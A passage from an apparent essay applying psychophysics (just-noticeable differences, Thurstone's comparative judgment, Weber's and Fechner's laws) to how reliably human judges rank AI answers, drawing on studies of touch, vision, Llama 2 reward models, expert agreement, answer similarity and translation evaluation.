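Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010), in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, repeated the test for touch. Five people rested a finger on a small vibrating contact. Each trial had three one-second intervals, one of which contained a vibration strong enough for people to identify it about 80% of the time. If their first choice was wrong, they chose again between the other two intervals, and high-threshold theory predicted that they would be right 50% of the time. Their second choices were right in 150 of 223 cases, or 67%, and all five people were above 50%. In seven sessions with weaker vibrations, second choices were right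 between 51.5% and 60.7% of the time, with several results barely above chance.

The evidence from vision is more mixed. When Solomon repeated the experiment with faint patterns, two of three observers gave results like those of 1961. The third was Solomon, whose second choices fitted a high threshold, but Solomon could not rule out having picked them at random. An earlier attempt by other researchers had found second choices better than chance in only one of three observers. Solomon then ran the test with plainly visible patterns, one of which had slightly more contrast than the rest. Second choices tended to be more accurate than with faint patterns, and Solomon's results were now in line with the other observers'. This version is the closer parallel to judging AI answers, since a judge can see both answers and only has trouble ranking them.

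If biased replies were just guesses, a standard correction for guessing should remove their effect on the measured threshold. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* found that mice's thresholds, calculated under high-threshold theory, still shifted with the animals' bias after that correction.

These experiments are strong evidence against a sharp threshold anywhere near the JND, but they don't rule out a much lower one. Perez and colleagues cite evidence that people detect vibrations of up to about one micrometre equally often, which suggests that extremely weak stimuli may have no effect. A model with a low threshold can also account for the 1961 results, though Solomon found that it fit them slightly worse than signal detection models with no threshold.

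The second-choice test would be easy to run on AI answers. Suppose one of three answers is one JND better than the other two, which are equally good. Under Case V, a judge should rank the best answer first 62% of the time. When the first choice is wrong, the judge should rank the best answer second 68% of the time, whereas high-threshold theory again predicts 50%.

### What "cannot tell" means

If the curve is smooth, the claim that judges cannot tell two answers apart is usually too strong. At a gap of half a JND, which is below the conventional threshold, the better answer still wins about 632 of every 1,000 comparisons. At a tenth of a JND, it wins about 527. A single verdict on such a pair is nearly worthless, but enough verdicts together can be quite informative. It is more accurate to say that judges cannot reliably rank the two answers in one comparison, or that a test of a given size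 failed to find a difference.

Small influences unrelated to quality add up in the same way. Suppose judges' slight preference for bullet points gives a bulleted answer an advantage of a tenth of a JND. If the two answers are otherwise equally good, this raises the bulleted answer's share of the verdicts by nearly 3 percentage points. If the bulleted answer is already better by 2 JNDs, the same preference adds only about 1 point. Formatting, length and position therefore affect verdicts most when the answers are close in quality, which fits Prolific's finding that surface features decide many near ties. A steady majority for one of two similar answers shows that judges respond to some difference between them, but that difference may be unrelated to quality.

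### What verdicts on AI answers show

Llama 2 provides some large-scale evidence on whether judges of AI answers follow such a curve, because its judges rated how much better the chosen answer was. Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. They held out 1,000 labels from each batch and checked how often a reward model gave the higher score to the answer the judge had chosen.

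| Judge's rating of the chosen answer | Safety model, safety labels | Helpfulness model, helpfulness labels | Safety model, helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% | 52.2% |

In every column, accuracy falls towards 50% as the rating gets weaker. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the judges' subjectivity and their reliance on subtle details when two answers are similar. They also say that judges agreed with each other more often when the two answers were distinct, but give no figures for this.

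The pattern is what we would expect from a psychometric function, but it is only indirect evidence about the judges, because a reward model's accuracy depends on its own mistakes as well as theirs. The last two columns use the same helpfulness labels, so differences in judging cannot explain why one model scores 80.7% on the clearest pairs and the other 64.6%.

Let p be the chance that a single label matches the verdict most judges would give, and q the chance that the reward model does. If their mistakes are independent, the label and the model agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The 54.7% accuracy on the least certain helpfulness pairs could therefore come from a perfect model and judges who match the majority 54.7% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. It could also come from a model and judges who each match the majority about 65% of the time, in which case the judges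 are only moderately unreliable. Under the same assumption, the accuracy is a minimum for p, because even a perfect model could not agree with the labels more often than the majority does. On the clearest safety pairs, that minimum is 94.3%.

The ratings are also a problem because they come from the same judges, at the same moment, as the verdicts. A judge whose impressions happen to differ a lot on one occasion will report a large difference and will also be more likely to have the order right. Accuracy would therefore rise with the rating even if the quality gap were identical in every pair. If every gap were exactly one JND, verdicts in Thurstone's model would be right 94% of the time when the two impressions differed by twice the comparison noise, and 53% of the time when they differed by a tenth of it. This range is almost the same as the one in the safety column, even though the gap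 never changes. The Llama 2 figures show that judges have some idea of when their verdicts are reliable, but they do not show how reliability changes with the quality gap.

### Experts and long reports

Measuring agreement between people avoids the reward model's own errors. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that answer computer-science questions with long, referenced reports. The judges were five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. An expert read three reports on the same question, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and ranked them gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set, and the researchers turned the rankings into 600 pairwise comparisons.

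The experts agreed on 55.0% of the comparisons overall. They agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the systems ranked first and last, but on only 55.3% of those between the top two. Groups of three systems followed the same pattern, with 64.1% agreement when the systems were far apart in quality and 57.0% for the top three. Hwang and colleagues give this as one reason their overall figure is lower than those of similar studies, several of which report between 68% and 84%. The experts' agreement with an AI judge dropped more sharply, from 83.7% for the first and last systems to 43.4% for the top two.

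This is the direction a psychometric function predicts, and the data come from recent systems and qualified people. But agreement rates cannot be plotted directly on the curve, because agreement is naturally lower than accuracy. If two judges each pick the better answer 75% of the time, independently and with no ties, they agree on only 62.5% of comparisons (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). Ties complicate matters further, because Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other named a winner. They report that giving half credit for these cases would raise overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That figure must involve another adjustment, since half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%. Still, it suggests that experts rarely named opposite winners.

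The samples are also small. If the six systems appeared equally often, each pair was compared about 40 times, and the 18-point difference between the most distant pair and the closest has a standard error of about 10 points. Agreement across all six systems was no higher than for the top two, which is odd because the full set includes many pairs that are further apart. One system, Elicit, accounts for part of this, since agreement rises to 57.0% without it.

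The study also used the experts' rankings to measure how close the systems were. A system finishes far above another partly because experts agreed its reports were better, so some link between distance in the rankings and agreement is built in. The top two systems were also related, which may have made their reports similar in ways beyond quality.

### What a proper measurement needs

An experimenter tracing the curve for AI answers would have to set the quality gap without using the verdicts under study, and then collect many verdicts at each gap. Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) took a similar approach with images in *Learning to Observe*. They brightened or darkened one object in a photograph by a known amount, showed the altered and original versions side by side for five seconds, and asked which was the original. Each of 120 people judged 15 photographs, with at least 20 trials for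 each photograph. After every answer, a program chose the next change in brightness so that most trials fell near the threshold. The researchers also marked the object so that no one failed by looking in the wrong place. They then fitted a psychometric function and read off the 75% point.

Even with such control, a JND may not carry over from one case to the next. Isoranta and colleagues measured the similarity of their images with a formula that gives 1 for identical images. The JND was at a similarity of 0.984 for one photograph and 0.956 for another. A third photograph had no JND on their definition, because people said "different" more than half the time even for the most similar pairs. The researchers concluded that no general value of computed similarity corresponds to a JND. AI answers vary at least as much as photographs, so one JND is unlikely to hold for both poems and answers to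 tax questions.

There is no formula for the quality of a paragraph, but the gap in quality between two answers can still be measured independently of the verdicts. An experimenter could plant one, two or four factual errors in copies of a sound answer and use the number of errors to measure the gap, as grams do in experiments with weights. Alternatively, one panel of judges could place the answers on a scale and a second panel could supply the verdicts for the curve.

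Each point on the curve needs considerably more than twenty verdicts, because twenty verdicts on a pair with a true rate of 75% could easily produce 65% or 85%. Repetition is harder with text than with photographs because judges who have read two answers once will probably remember them, so most of the repetitions would have to come from different people. The slope would then reflect differences of taste as well as each judge's own inconsistency, and only test-retest agreement can separate the two. If the pairs are made by planting errors, the two answers would share nearly all of their wording, so the resulting JND might not apply to a pair written independently.

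## Equal in quality and alike in wording

Planting a small error in a copy of an answer produces a pair that is close in both quality and wording, but answers can be close in only one of these ways. If one answer gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult as 4 grams and its copy gives it as 40, the texts are almost identical, but the copy is dangerous. Two essays on opposite sides of a question may be equally good and have hardly a sentence in common. People might call either pair "similar", but under Thurstone's law a smaller quality gap makes verdicts less reliable, while shared text should make them more reliable at any given gap.

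### What shared text does to the noise

Shared text matters through r, the correlation between the deviations of the two impressions. If both answers have the dispersion σ, the comparison noise is

σ√(2(1 − r))

Suppose both answers open with the same paragraph, and the judge happens to find it unusually clear today. Both impressions rise by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Only fluctuations in how the judge sees the rest of the text can change the verdict. In a simple model, each answer has ten paragraphs that contribute equally to the dispersion, and the judge's impression of a shared paragraph is the same in both answers. Then r is the fraction of paragraphs the answers share, so if they share nine of the ten, r is 0.9.

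The table shows the effect on a gap of half a dispersion.

| r | Comparison noise, in dispersions | Share of verdicts for the better answer | JND, in dispersions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 64% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 87% | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | over 99.9% | 0.10 |

Near-copies can still be hard to rank in practice, because answers that share more text usually differ less in quality. If the quality differences between unshared paragraphs are random and independent, the typical gap in quality shrinks exactly as fast as the noise, and judges do no better on near-copies than on other pairs. Shared text helps when the gap stays large, as when one answer gives the wrong dose.

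### Whether r is near zero for AI answers

Thurstone noted that the arithmetic is easier if the correlation r is either zero or one, and he chose zero because he expected little contrast between complex specimens. He presented this as a conjecture that still needed to be tested by experiment. He also thought there was little contrast when the difference between specimens is small, and scales like his rely on differences near the just noticeable difference (JND).

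These are reasons to expect little negative correlation, but they are much weaker reasons to rule out positive correlation. Thurstone attributed positive correlation only to the judge's mood. He did not consider shared content as a cause, perhaps because two handwriting specimens have no strokes in common.

Two answers from the same AI model to the same prompt tend to make the same points in different words. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts, with at least 30 answers per model to each prompt. On a measure of overall meaning, two answers from the same model to the same prompt were 0.101 apart on average, compared with 0.176 for answers from two different models and 0.895 for answers picked at random across all prompts. On a measure of matching word sequences, the same-model answers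 were 0.736 apart and the random ones 0.910.

The effect on r depends on why a judge's impressions fluctuate. If the judge is unsure whether the advice is sound, and both answers give the same advice, the doubt affects both and r is positive. If the judge's reaction to particular phrases varies, r could still be near zero. The judge's mood would raise r in either case. Zero therefore looks too low for two samples from one model, but nobody appears to have measured r for AI answers. The value of r may also be rising. Among the open models that Qiu and colleagues followed from 2024 to 2026, the distance between answers from the same model fell significantly on 17 of 25 measures and rose significantly on 5.

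If r were the same for every pair, ignoring it would only change the unit of the scale. When r varies, ignoring it distorts some gaps more than others. An answer that is better by half a dispersion wins 87% of the time when r is 0.9, but Case V, which assumes r is zero, converts that 87% into a gap of 1.58 dispersions. A standard reward model also assumes the same noise for every pair, so it would tend to exaggerate the gap in the same way.

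### Rectangles, ponies and phone plans

Researchers who study choice have found that similar options are easier to compare. In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to inmates of a Michigan prison and asked which had the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and people picked each half the time when the two were paired. The third was slightly larger than both. People picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% against the other.

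The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, so it cannot explain the result by itself. In Thurstone's terms, the noise was about 2.4 times as large for the dissimilar shapes. If the dispersions were equal and r was zero for the dissimilar pair, r must have been about 0.82 for the similar one. Case V and Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce these percentages, because under either model a rectangle that beats one of two equal rivals 85% of the time must beat the other just as often.

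He and Natenzon analyse a broader family of models, in which the chance that option A beats option B is

F(value difference ÷ distance between A and B)

Here F is an increasing function, and the distance measures how different the options are. It must behave like an ordinary distance, so the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Thurstone's law with correlated impressions belongs to this family, with the comparison noise as the distance. Case V and Bradley-Terry are the special cases in which every pair is equally far apart.

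He and Natenzon proved that win rates fit some model of this family exactly when they satisfy one rule. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C more often than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. With rates of 60% and 80%, A must beat C more than 60% of the time, whereas Case V would require more than 80%. The win rates for the rectangles satisfy the looser rule. So do the mating choices of female túngara frogs, which also violate the stricter one.

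An old example shows why the stricter rule is unreasonable. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. When the shopkeeper brings out an identical bicycle with a bell, the child still hesitates between it and the pony, but would immediately choose it over the plain bicycle. Suppose the bell adds a tenth of a dispersion, and r is 0.99 between the bicycles and zero between either bicycle and the pony. The child would then choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 76% of the time, and over the pony 53% of the time. Similarly, a lightly edited AI answer could clearly beat the original but do hardly any better than the original against a rival's answer.

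Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, attribute the effect to the need to weigh advantages against disadvantages. They measure the distance between options with several features by adding up the differences in value on each feature, regardless of which option is ahead. For example, suppose one option scores 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important features, and another scores 3, 15 and 5. The totals are 26 and 23, so the value difference is 3, but the distance is 7 + 8 + 4 = 19. If the first option scored 3, 14 and 9 instead, the value difference would still be 3, but the distance would fall to 5. The second comparison should be easier because it involves smaller tradeoffs.

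Shubatt and Yang tested this on 662 choices between phone plans with two to four kinds of charge. Participants chose for a customer whose data use was known and earned more for picking the cheaper plan, so each choice had a right answer. The error rate was around 5% when one plan was better or nearly as good on every charge, and about five times as high when the value difference was smallest relative to the distance. The relationship remained when they controlled for the value difference itself.

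This is good evidence that similarity helps, apart from any effect of the gap. But a phone plan has at most four numbers, all in plain view, and a rectangle has only a height and a width. In an answer of several hundred words, the judge may not notice what differs.

### Finding the difference

As r approaches one, the noise in Thurstone's formula approaches zero, so a judge should always choose correctly, however small the gap. This is hard to believe when two long answers differ by one digit, because the formula assumes that the difference affects the judge's impressions, and a judge may skip over the digit.

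It helps to treat the comparison as two stages. The judge detects the difference with probability q, and a judge who has detected it then chooses the better answer with probability p. If judges otherwise guess evenly, the share of correct verdicts is

qp + (1 − q)/2

When r is 0.9 and the quality gap is half a standard deviation, p is 87%. If the judge notices the difference only half the time and guesses otherwise, the share of correct verdicts drops to 68%. A judge who notices the difference less than about 38% of the time does worse than on two unrelated answers with the same gap, where r is zero and the difference is obvious. A more serious error cannot fully make up for a low detection rate, because a judge who misses half of such errors can be right at most 75% of the time.

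The formula has the same form as high-threshold theory, which did poorly in most of the experiments on vibrations and visual patterns. An all-or-nothing step is more plausible here, since a judge either compares the two digits or does not. It is still a simplification, because a judge might find one answer slightly odd without knowing why.

Research on proofreading suggests some of what affects q. Shafto, in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, cites findings that readers need more attention to detect errors that show only when several words are related to each other than to detect errors within a single word. Harder texts also demand more attention. A wrong dose is an error of the first kind, because "40 grams" is correct English.

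Having just read a nearly identical answer may make errors in the second one easier or harder to notice. *Proofreading familiar text* reports that people found spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew, apparently because they processed the text more efficiently and still took in its meaning. This result may not apply to a wrong number, which is spelled correctly. Proofreaders also miss more errors in words they can predict from the context, and a second copy makes almost every word predictable.

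The closest evidence on AI output comes from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, viewing either one translation at a time or two side by side. When the same error appeared in both translations, the translators often marked it in one and missed it in the other. For Chinese to English, their consistency in marking the same words was 27% when they viewed the translations separately and 68% when they viewed them side by side. For English to German, it rose from 45% to 79%.

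An error that appears in both translations should cancel out, but it doesn't if the judge notices it in only one of them. Reading the translations separately therefore creates false differences between them and lowers r. Seeing translations side by side also seems to have a lasting effect, because consistency improved by nearly 20 percentage points even for translations that the translators had not seen together.

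Song and colleagues also chose pairs of systems that were similar in quality but varied in how much wording their translations shared. Agreement between translators was not clearly related to the amount of shared wording. This is evidence against a large benefit from similar text, at least in ordinary pairs, where the gap may shrink along with the noise. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only five pairs of systems for each language pair, and translations of one source always share most of their meaning. In the side-by-side conditions, agreement was highest for the shortest passages, as expected if translators have difficulty finding differences. Song and colleagues suggest that longer passages put more strain on the translators.

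Judges can at least recognise identical answers. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate the similarity of pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5, and gave each person two identical pairs as an attention check. Each person rated overall similarity on one day, then similarity in meaning and in form the next. Of the 48 ratings of identical pairs, 46 were a 5 and the other two were a 4.

The instructions told people to ignore which answer was better, so the ratings measure similarity and don't show which answer people would have preferred if forced to choose. The ratings also don't show that people would have noticed one altered digit, because someone who missed it would also have given a 5.

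Shared formatting may make answers with different content seem more alike. Qiu and colleagues edited three pairs of answers with dissimilar content so that both answers in each pair had the same kinds of formatting, such as headings and bullet points. People rated the meanings of these answers as less alike than those of ordinary dissimilar pairs (1.75 to 2.50, against an average of 2.62), but rated their overall similarity as high or higher (2.13 to 2.63, against 2.13). Three pairs are too few to confirm the effect.

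### Three pairs of answers

The two stages lead to different predictions for different kinds of pair. With the paracetamol answers, r is close to one and the gap is large, so choosing correctly depends almost entirely on noticing that the numbers differ and knowing which is right. If 60% of judges notice the discrepancy and 80% of those know the correct dose, 48% choose correctly because they know the answer. The rest guess, and half of them are right, which brings the total to 74%. Highlighting the words that differ would raise it to 90% if every judge then noticed. Highlighting should help far less when the answers share little wording, which an experiment could test.

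Suppose two answers give the same advice about replacing a boiler, but one starts with the recommendation and the other ends with it. Judges will see at once that the order differs, but will find it harder to tell that the content is the same. In Qiu and colleagues' study, people agreed much more about similarity of form than about similarity of meaning (0.606 and 0.329, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Judges who recognise the shared content can set it aside, and even a mild preference for recommendations that come first may then produce a large majority. Other judges may credit one answer with a point and overlook the same point in the other, much as the translators did with errors.

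The third pair explains compound interest, one answer with a formula and the other with a story about a savings account. If they are equally good, each should win half the time, unless surface features such as length sway the judge. The difference is obvious, but the judge has to weigh rigour against ease of reading, and there is little shared text to cancel out. Thurstone's assumption that r is near zero is most plausible here. Improving one explanation by half a dispersion would raise its share of the verdicts only to 64%. Reaching 87% would take an improvement of 1.58 dispersions, about three times the gap needed when r is 0.9.

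## Whether better answers need a larger difference to be told apart

In Thurstone's Case V, an answer that is better by 0.95 dispersions wins 75% of the time, whether both answers are bad or both are excellent. With weights, by contrast, a person who can just feel a 4-gram difference between two light ones will miss the same difference between two heavy ones. If judges perceive quality the way people perceive weight, they should need a larger improvement to notice it in a strong model's answers than in a weak model's.

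### Weber's law and Fechner's scale

Weber's law holds that the JND is a constant fraction of the level, called the Weber fraction. For small lifted weights this fraction is about 0.04, according to Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850*, a set of notes on Fechner's work. The JND is then about 4 grams for a 100-gram weight and 40 grams for a 1,000-gram weight.

Fechner used JNDs as steps for measuring sensation. Starting from 100 grams, the steps lead to 104, 108.2 and 112.5 grams. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.04, so the number of steps to any heavier weight is

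ln(weight ÷ 100) ÷ ln 1.04

It takes about 18 steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 18 to get from 200 to 400.

This calculation says nothing yet about how heavy the weights feel. Fechner added the assumption that every JND feels like an equally large increase. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), his last statement of the theory, he argued that all measurement works by adding up magnitudes that people judge equal. If JNDs are equal in this sense, counting them gives a scale of sensation:

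sensation = m ln(S ÷ S₀)

Here S is the strength of the stimulus, and m sets the unit. S₀ is the absolute threshold, the weakest stimulus that a person can detect, where the sensation is zero. This formula is called Fechner's law. Many textbooks treat Weber's law and Fechner's law as a single "Weber–Fechner law", but Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, objects that either law can be true without the other.

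### Whether every JND feels the same

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens rejected Fechner's assumption. He asked people directly how loud a sound or how bright a light seemed. Their replies suggested that equal ratios of physical intensity produce equal ratios of sensation, which makes sensation a power of the intensity instead of its logarithm. For loudness the exponent is about 0.3, so a tenfold increase in intensity roughly doubles the loudness.

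On this account, a JND feels larger at higher levels. For example, Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, says people would confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) more often than tones of 1.0 and 1.5 sones, although the first two are twice as far apart. He made the same complaint about Thurstone's method, arguing that when people judge how much there is of something, the discriminal dispersion is not constant and may grow in proportion to the sensation. Case V would then turn equal ratios of sensation into equal distances on its scale.

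Stevens made an exception for properties such as pitch and position, where JNDs do seem subjectively equal. It is unclear whether answer quality is more like loudness or pitch. Algom also points out that Stevens treated the numbers people gave as direct readings of their sensations without justifying that step. The dispute matters for claims that one answer is "twice as good" as another. It matters less for predicting verdicts, because both sides accept Weber's law as at least a rough guide to which stimuli people confuse.

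### Where Weber's law fails

Weber's law often fails for weak stimuli, where the Weber fraction rises. The usual correction adds a constant, c, to the level:

JND = k(S + c)

Suppose k is 0.04 and c is 10 grams. At 1,000 grams the JND is 40.4 grams, or about 4% of the weight. At 10 grams it is 0.8 grams, or 8%, and at 1 gram it is 0.44 grams, or 44%. Adding c hardly changes the JND for heavy weights, but it keeps the JND from approaching zero as the weight does.

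Even well above the threshold, the JND may not grow exactly in proportion to the level. Algom reports that for sound, it grows roughly as intensity to the power of 0.8 to 0.9, a pattern called the "near miss" to Weber's law. A hundredfold increase in intensity then multiplies the JND by about 40 to 63. George Fullerton and James Cattell proposed a square-root law in 1892, under which the same increase would multiply it by only 10.

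### How a Weber effect can enter Thurstone's law

Case V assumes equal dispersions, which makes the JND the same everywhere on its scale, so it cannot produce a Weber effect there. The question makes sense only when someone measures quality by something other than the verdicts, such as the number of good points in an answer. A Weber effect could then arise because each extra point adds less perceived quality than the one before, as in Fechner's law, or because each point adds the same amount while the dispersions grow, as Stevens would expect.

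Thurstone invented a numerical example to show that growing dispersions can be enough to make stimuli higher on a scale need a wider gap to be told apart. Six stimuli increase in size by 10% at a time, from 10 to 16.1, and the scale value of each is the square of its size, so the gaps on the scale widen from 21 between the first two to about 45 between the last two. But the dispersions also grow, from 20 to 51.9, so people would still tell each stimulus from the next 75% of the time, as Weber's law requires, even though the scale doesn't follow Fechner's law.

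Verdicts alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both can produce the same win rates. A standard reward model would fit the verdicts with constant noise in either case. If judges follow Weber's law for the number of good points in an answer, the model will learn to add less reward for a twenty-first good point than for a third.

### The argument that stronger models are harder to rank

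Applied to AI models, the argument from Weber's law needs four premises:

1. Judges respond to the amount of something in an answer, such as the number of good points.
2. Answers from stronger models contain more of it.
3. The JND grows in proportion to the amount.
4. The differences between competing answers do not grow as fast.

If all four are true, judges will find it harder to rank two strong models than two weak ones, even when both pairs differ by the same number of good points.

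The third premise applies only to judges who form an impression of the amount. Algom points out that Weber's law does not hold for exact numbers, because even a young child can tell 3 from 4. One study reported a Weber fraction of 8% for natural numbers, which would mean that the closest number people can tell from 200 is 216. Algom calls this absurd. The law does apply to numerosity, the impression of how many things there are. Thurstone used a property of this kind in *Fechner's Law and the Method of Equal-Appearing Intervals*, where 101 people sorted cards by how densely dots seemed to cover them. A judge who ticks off points against a list may therefore show no Weber effect, while one who goes by an overall impression of each answer might.

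Even then, the JND could grow more slowly than Weber's law requires. Suppose a judge notices each good point with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and picks the answer with more noticed points, tossing a coin to break ties. An answer with three points then beats one with two about 79% of the time, while an answer with 21 beats one with 20 about 62% of the time. The noise in the judge's count grows only with the square root of the number of points, so four times as many points would roughly double the JND, rather than quadruple it as Weber's law predicts.

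The fourth premise is also doubtful. If strong models' answers contain twice as many good points as weaker models' answers, and the difference between two answers also doubles, the ratio of the difference to the total stays the same, so Weber's law predicts that they will be no harder to tell apart.

Judges may also notice the twenty-first point but not care much about it. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that the perceived value of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. This leads to a logarithmic scale like Fechner's without using JNDs. Asking one group of judges which answer makes more good points, and another group which answer is better, would help separate the two explanations. If judges fail to notice the extra point, both groups should be unreliable, but if they notice it and don't care much, only the second group should be.

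### Good points and errors

The argument reverses if judges respond to errors rather than good points. Going from 20 good points to 21 is a 5% increase, which is harder to see than the 50% increase from 2 to 3. But going from 2 errors to 1 halves the number, while going from 20 to 19 reduces it by only 5%. Because a strong model makes fewer errors, judges should notice each one it avoids more easily than each one a weak model avoids.

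The same pair of answers can lead to both predictions. Suppose a complete answer covers 22 points, and each omission counts as an error. Two weak answers cover 2 and 3 points, so they omit 20 and 19. Two strong answers cover 20 and 21, so they omit 2 and 1. Both pairs differ by one point. The table shows how often the better answer in each pair should win under Fechner's logarithmic scale with constant dispersions, using a Weber fraction of 0.25 for illustration.

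| Pair of answers | Wins if judges respond to points covered | Wins if judges respond to points omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: 2 and 3 covered, 20 and 19 omitted | 89% | 56% |
| Strong: 20 and 21 covered, 2 and 1 omitted | 56% | 98% |

Weber's law therefore makes no prediction about strong models until someone specifies what judges respond to. Thurstone raised a similar problem about circles, whose size can mean diameter or area. Fechner's law can hold for both, contrary to his claim. The logarithm of the area is twice the logarithm of the diameter plus a constant, so a scale that is logarithmic in one is also logarithmic in the other. The same is not true of points covered and points omitted, because subtracting from a total does not preserve ratios.

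The 98% in the table is probably too high. It assumes that Weber's law holds for one or two errors, but for physical stimuli the law is least reliable near zero. If the corrected formula applies with c equal to two errors, the figure falls to 81%. The judge also has to notice the errors, and those that remain in a strong model's answers may be the subtle ones.

Whether judges respond more to errors or to strengths probably depends on the task. The professional translators in Song and colleagues' study were told to mark errors, and someone checking a tax calculation will also look for mistakes. A reader choosing between two poems, or two lists of party ideas, is more likely to respond to their strengths. Stronger models could therefore become harder to rank on some tasks and easier on others, even if Weber's law held perfectly for both.

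### Larger JNDs or smaller gaps

A simpler explanation is that strong models may be hard to rank because their answers differ less than before, without any Weber effect. Win rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they depend on the ratio of the gap to the JND, which falls if the gap shrinks or the JND grows.

On a rough calculation, smaller gaps between models seem to be the more important cause. In a year, the spread among Arena's leading models fell from about 97 rating points to 25, or about a quarter of its earlier size. If the leaders still differed by the same number of good points, their answers would need to contain nearly four times as many good points as a year earlier for Weber's law to explain the fall, which seems implausible. If judges respond to errors and the models now make fewer of them, Weber's law would make the same difference easier to notice,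 so the gap in errors must have shrunk even more than the rating spread.

A near-even split between two models can mean that the gap in quality has shrunk, so the choice between them matters less to users. It can also mean that the just-noticeable difference (JND) has grown, and judges may be missing a difference that matters. In that case, counting errors or checking answers against a list of points would reveal differences that overall verdicts do not.

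### Judging correlation in scatterplots

Weber-like patterns also appear in judgments more complex than the heaviness of a weight. A scatterplot shows pairs of measurements as dots, and their correlation, r, describes how closely the dots follow a straight line. It is 0 when there is no linear trend and 1 when the dots lie exactly on a rising line. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, showed 20 people two plots of 100 dots side by side and asked which had the higher correlation. After each right answer the difference shrank by 0.01, and after each wrong one it grew by 0.03. The two kinds of change balance when people are right 75% of the time, which gives the JND:

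JND = 0.24 × (1.10 − r)

The just noticeable difference (JND) is about 0.19 when r, the average correlation of the two plots, is 0.3, but only 0.05 when r is 0.9, so people become more sensitive as the correlation gets stronger. The JND is proportional to the distance from a point just beyond perfect correlation. A judge who responds to errors would judge answers in much the same way, noticing small changes most easily when the answers are nearly perfect. The Weber fraction of 0.24 is much larger than the 0.02 to 0.08 that Rensink and Baldridge give as typical for simple physical properties.

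The same people also adjusted a plot until its correlation looked halfway between those of two others. The resulting scale of perceived correlation closely matched the one that Rensink and Baldridge calculated by treating JNDs as equal steps. This supports Fechner's assumption, at least for scatterplots. Stevens would probably not have accepted the test, since he thought people make systematic errors when they look for the midpoint between two amounts.

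Weber's law fits less well when researchers look at individuals. In *Beyond Weber's Law*, Kay and Heer (2015) reanalysed a larger experiment in which 1,687 people judged correlation in nine kinds of chart. The original analysis had fitted straight lines to JNDs averaged across people, which hid most of the variation between them. Kay and Heer fitted the individual JNDs and found that a straight line described the logarithm of the JND better than the JND itself. In their model, JNDs for scatterplots still fall as the correlation rises, but they do not follow Weber's law.

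The pattern may come more from the images than from a general law of judgment. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to pick the plot with the higher correlation. The model used about 1,000 statistics of each image, such as the strength of edges in different directions, and was trained without human judgments. Its JNDs fell as correlation rose, much as people's did, and at all six correlations tested they were within or very close to the margin of error of the human averages. Strong correlations may therefore be easier to tell apart because a small change in correlation alters the image more. For AI answers, the equivalent question is how much the text visibly changes as its quality improves.

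People can also judge differences more finely near a natural end point. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), 150 people judged whether pairs of simple images differed in one of six properties. Only colour saturation followed Weber's law over its whole range. People distinguished lengths and areas more finely near both ends of the scale, with especially steep improvement near the maximum, where a line almost filled the space available. The researchers suggest that people used the edge of the space as a reference. A question with a complete, correct answer has a similar end point, unlike a request for a poem.

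### What is known about text

No Weber fraction has been found for the quality of a text, the number of its errors or its length, so Weber's law applies to AI answers only by analogy. The closest measurement is of sentiment. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) used scores for each term and people's judgments of which was more positive to estimate the smallest difference in positivity that people can perceive between two terms, which was 0.069 on its scale. This was the smallest difference at which agreement between people was better than chance with 99.9% confidence, so it is not a JND at the 75% point and would probably shrink with more data. It is also a single average for the whole scale, and a test of Weber's law would need separate figures for mildly and strongly positive terms.

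An experiment on AI answers could use questions with an agreed list of points, and pairs of answers that differ by one point, such as 2 against 3, 10 against 11 and 20 against 21. Different writers would have to produce the two answers in each pair, with similar style and similar length per point. Deleting a point from a copy of an answer would be easier, but the longer answers would then share more of their text, which reduces the comparison noise and could hide a Weber effect. If judges respond to good points, they should choose the better answer less often as the number of points increases, whereas if they respond to omissions, they should choose it more often.

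## What a verdict of "no difference" means

Meta required its Llama 2 judges to pick a winner, so they could not report that two answers seemed equally good. Visitors to Arena can vote for a tie, and they often do. A judge may vote for a tie because the answers are equal in quality, because they missed a real difference, or because they saw many differences but couldn't say which answer they favoured.

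### Coffee with a little more sugar

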